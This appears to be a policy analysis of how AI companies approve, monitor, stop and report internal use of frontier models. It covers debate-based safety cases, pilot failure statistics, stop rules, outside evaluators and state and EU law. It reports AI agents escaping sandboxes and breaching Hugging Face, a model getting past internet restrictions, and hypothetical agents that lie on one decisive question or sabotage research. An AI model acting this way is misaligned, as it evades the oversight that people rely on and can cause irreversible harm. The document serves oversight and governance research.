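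In debate training, AI systems try to expose flaws in each other's answers, and a judge decides which has the better argument. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that honesty becomes the winning strategy even on questions the judge could not answer alone. The sketch needs four claims: the agent has become good at the debate game; being good at it implies the agent is mostly honest; the agent stays about as honest during deployment, with the help of continued training; and the deployment can tolerate some errors.

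The last claim is necessary because this kind of training can at best limit the average error. If the argument shows that at most 1 percent of the agent's answers are wrong, then up to 100 of its answers to 10,000 research questions could be wrong. A research team could tolerate that if each answer made only a small contribution and later work corrected the mistakes. But if one answer determined whether an agent got access to the model's weights, an error there could be enough for an escape. A misaligned agent might answer the other 9,999 questions correctly and lie only on that one, and its average error would be 0.01 percent.

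A bound on average error could therefore help show that an agent won't ruin a research programme through many small acts of sabotage, which are hard for Anthropic's monitoring to detect. It does little to show that an agent won't copy its weights or take over another organisation's computers. A company could use a debate-trained agent for research without letting it make decisions that have irreversible consequences, but the case for safety would then depend on those restrictions as well as the training.

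The sketch depends on unfinished research. Among other things, training has to explore enough possible behaviour that the agent can't avoid showing its abilities, and the judge has to be good enough that exposing a lie reliably wins.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that AI researchers' work on safety cases has serious limitations and should draw more on the methods that safety engineers developed in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Engineers there typically analyse hazards while designing a system, and update the safety case as the system and its use change. An AI company that waits until after training to make the case that a model is safe has lost the chance to make the model easier to assess, for example by keeping grading from shaping the model's written reasoning.

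Their criticism applies more to the model itself than to the separate controls around it, which a company can redesign at any time. It also doesn't show that a better method would produce a numerical estimate of the risk. The older industries have failure data for valves, pumps and engines, but nobody has comparable data on how often a new model hides a dangerous goal. OpenAI has said that safety cases remain an aspiration.

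## Deciding, widening access in stages, and stopping

Someone has to read the safety case and decide whether staff may start using the model. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Each review covers the safeguards as well as the model.

During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. Containment is less effective once employees connect a model to the internet and the company's own systems. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring. When a model enters internal deployment, the company therefore starts to depend heavily on the claim that the model won't misuse its access, which is the hardest claim to test.

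### Who prepares the evidence and who can refuse

According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI requires researchers to link an approved safety case to every job in which a model acts as an agent. For larger decisions, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

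The advisory group therefore has no veto, and leadership could approve a model that the group wanted to hold back. OpenAI's November statement specifies only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group, so it is unclear how many internal deployments the group sees. The board committee has more power, because OpenAI gave it authority to delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. But Tweakers describes that authority only for releases, which do not include internal deployments.

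If leadership can still overrule a refusal to approve a model, it should at least have to send the board committee its reasons in writing before staff start using the model. This would add little work, because OpenAI already records why it considers a model's risk acceptable.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows that much of the evidence can arrive after the decision. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let agents use the model widely. Staff had a first version from 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post on release policy. Anthropic's risk report on the model is dated 7 April, six weeks later. By then the model was writing code and generating data across the company, often with little human interaction.

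For that report, Anthropic combined an alignment audit, checks on the training data, tests of covert abilities, experience with earlier models and a pilot of internal use. The pilot is useful evidence, but no company can have it before the first use. The report could therefore justify continuing to use Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had to decide to start using it without evidence from the pilot.

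Anthropic also disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It didn't consider them a significant safety risk at the model's level of capability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. A 24-hour review is especially likely to miss such errors, because a day leaves little time to discover that a test was faulty.

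The unredacted report went to an internal Stress-Testing Team and was also open to other technical staff. They could object, but by then their colleagues already relied on the model. In 2025, Stix and colleagues had recommended that companies test for scheming, and test whether their controls would hold, before any internal use. OpenAI's rule requiring a review before each stage is closer to that recommendation, though OpenAI also had to pause its long-horizon model after internal use revealed failures that its tests had missed.

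### What the first users get

The first users should be few, and their model should have narrow permissions, which matter more than the number of users. But limited permissions alone could not rule out any of the six pathways for Mythos Preview. The model could not manage access controls, for example, yet Anthropic acknowledged that it still had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about.

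Evidence from a pilot applies fairly well when a company adds users who do the same kind of work, but poorly when it adds permissions, because the earlier sessions never tested them. A company should therefore add users and permissions at different times, and start a new count of clean sessions whenever it adds a permission.

### What a pilot can justify

Suppose a company has finished a pilot and wants to allow another 100,000 sessions of the same work. The table gives two possible results, with upper bounds at 95 percent confidence.

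| Pilot result | Observed failure rate | Upper bound on the rate | Failures in the next 100,000 sessions at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No severe failures in 1,000 sessions | 0% | 0.3% | about 300 |
| One severe failure in 5,000 sessions | 0.02% | about 0.095% | about 95 |

The clean pilot leaves open the possibility of about 300 severe failures, so it can't justify the wider use by itself. Expanding in smaller steps doesn't solve this problem, because the risks of the steps accumulate. If the company began by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 99 percent chance that the next ten sessions will be clean. But if the company keeps growing by 1 percent at a time, the same formula gives it a 1 percent chance of reaching 100,000 sessions in total without a failure, the same as if it had expanded in one step.

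That starting belief is pessimistic, and a good safety case would justify better odds. But whatever the odds, dividing the same use of the same model into stages doesn't change the chance that a failure eventually happens. It lets the company stop after one failure instead of discovering 300. This is valuable if the company notices the failure and can recover from it, but it helps very little if the failure is an escape.

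After a clean pilot, the company could reasonably extend the same low-risk work to more staff. It should keep the pilot's permissions and require human approval for anything irreversible. Once it has 300,000 clean sessions, it can claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 for that work. It still has to use the safety case to support the claim that the model won't escape.

The failure in the longer pilot means that the model's safety case is very likely wrong, whether the true failure rate is 0.02 or 0.1 percent. This pilot has a lower upper bound than the clean one because it was five times as long, which is a bad reason to continue. To meet a 1 percent limit over ten million sessions, a model that fails at random needs a failure rate of about one in a billion. A model that good would have only a 1 in 200,000 chance of failing during a 5,000-session pilot. If the company had instead accepted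 a 1 percent chance that the model was badly flawed, the flaw is now probably real.

The company should stop the pilot, contain the damage and look for the cause, then search the other 4,999 sessions for similar failures that reviewers missed. Running the pilot longer to get a better estimate would risk harming someone else.

If a safeguard had blocked the harmful action, the company would have had a near miss instead of a severe failure. It should still suspend that kind of work until it knows why the model attempted the action. A safeguard that blocked the only known attempt could still miss up to 95 percent of such attempts.

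### What triggers a stop

A stop rule is most useful when nobody is sure what has happened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes such a rule. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which seems right because it is otherwise easy to put off dealing with an unexplained alarm.

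A month later, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to get past its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If this was a highest-priority alert, the August rule required a pause roughly two hours earlier.

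So the monitoring worked, and the delay came from the people and systems that had to act on it. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, as Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports. This was its second long interruption of the summer. After the Hugging Face attack, it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

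In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission before producing more output. Once someone revokes that permission, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds, regardless of what the job's own code does. If Control Room breaks down, every request is refused.

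The 35-second shutdown begins only when Control Room receives the instruction. Suppose the monitors take 15 minutes to raise an alarm, as in September, and the teams use their full 30 minutes to decide. The model could then keep running for about 45 and a half minutes, and the shutdown accounts for about 1 percent of that time. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero, as OpenAI hopes to do, would barely change the total.

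Whether 45 minutes is quick enough depends on the harm. It is too slow for any irreversible action that takes less time than that. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack with its new monitoring, and the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. In the original incident, the agents didn't breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours after that point, so even a slow decision would have been in time. However, as with OpenAI's other replay, the company knew about the incident when it built the safeguards.

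CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published any independent test of the system, how often it has stopped a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms. CIOL adds that the underlying research process may keep running after the model loses its permission. A program the model had already started might therefore continue. OpenAI built Control Room for research jobs, so the 35-second figure may not apply to employees' everyday use of a model.

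Stopping is expensive, which makes it tempting to restart early, so the conditions for restarting also need to be set in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI restored a restricted way for models to run code, then went through the suspended work one job at a time, giving priority to safety research. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. A company that had stopped everyday internal use could also restart in stages, starting with the work that has the fewest permissions.

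### What bends the decision

Competition can loosen a standard as well as rush a decision. AiNews quotes a clause in which OpenAI reserves the right, after a rigorous check, to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause makes some sense for public release, because OpenAI's model may add little danger if criminals can already get a dangerous one elsewhere. It makes much less sense for internal deployment, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't reduce the chance that OpenAI's own agents will sabotage its research or break into someone's servers.

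Employees may also see a risk that their leaders discount. Axios, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, reported on 24 November 2026 that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted the companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some thought the problems were fixable and others wanted training to stop. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that the sources described tests in which systems had become difficult, or at times impossible, to keep under control. According to Infobae, several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were and feared they would put profit first.

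An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was willing to hold a model back even at a cost, and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security.

The sources are anonymous, and these accounts don't show how many employees agree with them or identify a deployment that executives approved over a safety team's objection. Still, if the people who run the tests are more worried than the people who read the summaries, a board should want to know. A company could find out with little effort by asking everyone who worked on the safety case, before each decision, for a private estimate of the chance of severe failure, and giving the board all the answers. The board would probably view an official estimate of 0.5 percent very differently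 if a quarter of those people had put the chance at 5 percent or more.

### Internal audit and embedded evaluators

Boards in many industries use internal auditors to check whether staff follow the company's rules. The auditors are employees, but they normally report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. At an AI company, they could check whether someone approved the safety case before the first session, and whether the team on duty on 20 September followed the 30-minute rule. They would be less useful for judging whether the safety case was correct, because that takes expertise in the models.

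Few developers describe anything like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers in December 2025 and gave seven of them zero for involving internal audit. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75 percent. The scores reflect what companies had documented, so some may have had auditors they didn't mention.

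Embedded evaluators have expertise that auditors may lack, and their careers don't depend on the company. But the terms of their access limit what they can publish. According to thezvi, Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

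The other assessments are narrower. Transluce has six weeks to study OpenAI's alignment tests and can't share results about internal-only models with the public. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, although it had asked to analyse incidents inside the company. thezvi's most important complaint is that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Internal auditors could check this, but for now no outsider is doing so.

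The evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in outside safety work. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, thezvi worries that they will discourage others from talking. One of the three recalled asking colleagues why OpenAI was negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised outsiders employee-like access.

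Anthropic has promised broader access but chosen a less independent evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first evaluator will be Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work, which would address much of that objection.

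Both companies' arrangements are voluntary. An evaluator with good access might discover that a safety case is wrong, but the reported terms cover only what evaluators may see and publish, not whether they can stop a deployment. A company could write its stop rule so that an evaluator's warning of a serious flaw has the same effect as an unexplained alarm.

### The gap between internal and public models

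Employees told Axios that one option was to keep future frontier models for internal use and never release them. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this could increase the danger. A company that uses a model to help build its successor gives that model influence over the successor's goals. If the first model is misaligned, the successor may be too, and may be better at hiding it. Tests before public release could then come too late, because the company may already be unable to detect the problem or may depend too much on its AI systems to stop.

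Companies already use models heavily for this work. Transformer reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that it had increased the share of computing power dedicated to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months.

The post also argues that secrecy leaves everyone else unprepared. If the public sees only models that are many months old, governments and outside researchers will underestimate what is coming, and safety researchers will lack the best models to study and work with. The company also gains power that nobody else has. The post tentatively recommends that companies not delay a release unless they also slow development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it suggests releasing them publicly before the company uses them for that research.

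The usual objection to releasing a model is that people who want to misuse it would gain access. According to the post, delaying release probably does reduce the near-term risk from the first models capable of catastrophic misuse. But a potentially larger downside of release is that competitors could use the model in their own research or train on its outputs, which would speed up the whole industry. Delaying release may also eventually lead a company to restrict internal use.

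The argument is strongest against companies that hold back a release but continue their internal work as before. The added danger comes from building on the model while outsiders know less, since withholding a model doesn't itself make it more dangerous to its developer. A company can address part of this danger without a release by publishing what the model can do and giving selected researchers access, although the post's guess is that limited access misses most of the benefits.

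Anthropic and the post are closer on internal use than they first appear. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the company's trial of a 14-day wait before using a new model in frontier research is a small step in the direction the post recommends. The post concedes that internal use may help a developer assess alignment, but favors starting in settings with lower stakes than AI research.

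## What the law requires companies to assess and report

A company that never releases a model may still have to report the model's risks to a government. California's law on the most capable AI models took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's version takes effect a year later. EU rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but it is unclear whether they cover a model that only its developer uses.

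### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

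Every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't obtain these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The company must also publish a transparency report, but only when it deploys a model, which SB 53 defines as making the model available to a third party.

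The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, repeats most of this wording. The main differences are in enforcement.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Can the company choose a schedule other than every three months? | Yes, if it is reasonable | Only if the office agrees |
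| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Must developers register? | No | Yes, with renewal at least every two years |
| Highest fine for breaking the reporting rules | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

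California also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger. This provision doesn't mention journalists, so it may not have covered the employees who spoke to Axios in November. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that New York dropped whistleblower protections and third-party audits from its final law.

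### Severity without a probability

Neither state sets a maximum probability of harm. The California Legislature defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition doesn't specify how likely the harm must be for the risk to be material, or what likelihood is unacceptable. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the states require companies to follow their own plans but set no minimum standard for those plans.

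Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories choose their own "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and must give a "detailed justification" of why the remaining risk is acceptable.

A one percent limit would gain some legal force if a company published it in its framework. Under both state laws, the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claimed a risk of 0.8 percent would therefore need some basis for the figure.

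This gives companies a reason not to publish a number, because a promise to keep risk at "acceptable levels" is much harder to break. A company could also raise its limit from 1 to 3 percent, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The fines are also small. California's maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

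A company could exceed a one percent limit on break-ins without having an incident to report, because the laws may not cover some failures that the limit would. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, so it would probably have counted as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Even then, SB 53 excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test fits that description.

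### Whether the EU Act covers internal use

The EU AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the model together with whatever makes it usable, such as an agent's tools. Kwon and Casper argue that the Act covers most internal models. It applies to systems that a company puts into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use". Its rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model "on the market". Kwon and Casper argue that this can happen without a public release, because under Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal research agent with access to the company's code would fit this description.

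The third step is probably the weakest, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but is not binding by itself. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines arguments on both sides and calls the matter an "open question". Kwon and Casper are more confident, but they rely heavily on an earlier version of his analysis, so their reading is not independent support.

Two exemptions complicate the question. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system enters service. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption ends once the company puts the system to work, though a company could claim that using a model to build its successor is still development. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think this is meant for cases such as a deliberately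 misaligned model built for study, not for a model that speeds up the development of commercial products. The hardest case would be a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company does not intend to release. The exemption might apply if staff used such a model only for safety experiments, but it would be much harder to justify if the model also wrote code for products.

If the Act does apply, the Code covers internal use. Delaney and colleagues note that signatories must assess how well a model can automate AI research, and must protect against models that sabotage work or copy themselves to outside systems. Signatories must also tell the European AI Office how they use a model, including in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation" of other models.

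But most of this information belongs in the detailed Model Report, which a company must submit when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper say that for internal-only systems regulators mainly receive the company's general framework. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, it should require the detailed report too.

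### Gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in these laws. One is that neither state defines "extensively", so a company could claim that a six-week pilot with a few hundred users was not extensive. The omission matters less than they suggest, because the word appears only in the rule about reviewing safeguards, while the quarterly summaries cover any amount of internal use. A US Senate bill they also examine has a larger gap. It would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request, but its ban on deployment without compliance would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

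Another weakness is timing. An internal model that a company assesses in January may be much more capable by March, but the company has to update its disclosures early only if it decides that the model has changed substantially. At the rate Anthropic reported in August, its agents would make about three billion decisions between quarterly summaries. A company could also start using a model and replace it before a summary was due.

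The last weakness is that regulators depend on companies for nearly everything they know. They receive summaries without the test data, and neither state has an independent way to check the summaries. New York's register will show which companies are covered, but not which models they use internally. Government inspectors at nuclear plants, by contrast, work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

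Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin when staff start relying on a system for important work, or when it gains access to sensitive infrastructure. But a regulator can't easily tell when either happens. Duties could instead begin when the total computing power the model has used in operation passes a set limit, which is easier to check but tracks risk less closely. A company with a one percent limit already needs a ceiling on use, so it could file a new report when it reaches that ceiling.

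### Two proposals for fuller reports

Delaney and colleagues propose one reporting standard that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. The standard would apply to any internal system that is riskier than the company's public ones because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. The company would argue separately that the model won't cause severe harm by itself and that employees won't use it to do so. For each danger, the company would give evidence about means (the ability to cause harm), motive and opportunity.

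If a change undermined the safety case, the company would have 14 days to send the regulator an update. Otherwise it would report every three months. The report would include the strongest objections to its conclusion, explain any missing evidence and describe the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It would also give the share of known bad behaviour that the monitors catch and how often they raise false alarms.

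This would be a large improvement on a short summary, but it would not necessarily show whether a company met a one percent limit. Delaney and colleagues ask the company to show that internal use adds little risk compared with publicly available AI. A company could show that even if the total risk was 3 percent. They also leave out accidents caused by tasks that are too hard for the model, which some definitions of severe failure would include.

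Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for a workshop on technical AI governance in Seoul, focus on what a model does. They cover any model that works on research, training data, safety tests or core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if use changes significantly. Their full list covers capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, but they would start with four questions:

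- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments are active and how long each has lasted, but gave these questions lower priority. The questions are essential for a one percent limit, because nobody can convert a failure rate into a yearly risk without knowing how much the systems are used.

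They acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record could later expose them. This seems optimistic, because an unfavourable figure could delay a company's most valuable model. An honest company can also be mistaken. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Someone who had only read a report on those systems would probably have missed them.

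### What an outsider would need to check the limit

An outsider checking a one percent limit needs the numbers behind the estimate as well as the result. The table lists the suggested contents and readers of a report.

| What the company reports | What a reader can check | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| The limit, the events that count and the period | Whether an incident breaks the limit | Everyone |
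| Planned and actual sessions, by level of permission | Whether use has gone beyond what the estimate covers | Everyone, in rounded figures |
| Each step of the estimate, with its probability and evidence | Whether the arithmetic is right and which guess matters most | Everyone, without details that would help an attacker |
| The number of tests and failures, and any runs left out | The upper confidence bound | Everyone, but only evaluators see the test tasks |
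| How many planted failures the monitors caught | How many real failures they could have missed | Everyone for the total, regulators for each monitor |
| Severe failures and near misses | Whether the record fits the estimate | Everyone, with unfixed weaknesses left out |
| Who approved the use, and staff members' private estimates | Whether the official figure is unusually low | The board and regulators |

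For example, the 0.6 percent escape estimate discussed earlier included a 30 percent chance that the model finishes before anyone stops it. Suppose the 30 percent came from 20 staged escapes, 6 of which staff failed to stop. The upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 51 percent, and using it instead of 30 percent raises the escape estimate to just over 1 percent.

A reader would need the test results as well as the 0.6 percent figure to discover this and ask for more tests. If staff failed to stop 60 of 200 staged escapes, the share would still be 30 percent, but the upper bound would fall to about 36 percent and the total to about 0.7 percent. The reader could then examine the 10 percent chance that the model tries to escape, which is a judgement about its motives that staged escapes cannot test.

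### What a company may fairly keep confidential

Keeping some details secret makes the model safer. A malicious employee could use details of how a company vets staff and controls access, so Delaney and colleagues keep them in a confidential annex. They also warn that a misbehaving model might read a public report. Anthropic monitors only 0.2 percent of some internal traffic, and disclosing that figure helps critics judge the company's estimate but could also help a model choose where to misbehave. Test tasks should stay private too, since later models could learn to recognise them.

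Charnock and colleagues point out that publishing details of how a company uses its models could expose trade secrets about its research methods to competitors, and that news of a sudden shift of computing power to internal research could push competitors to speed up. They suggest that companies publish a general summary and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

Under California law, companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A company could therefore justify withholding the design of a monitor. It would have a much weaker case for withholding how many of 300 planted failures the monitor missed, because avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason.
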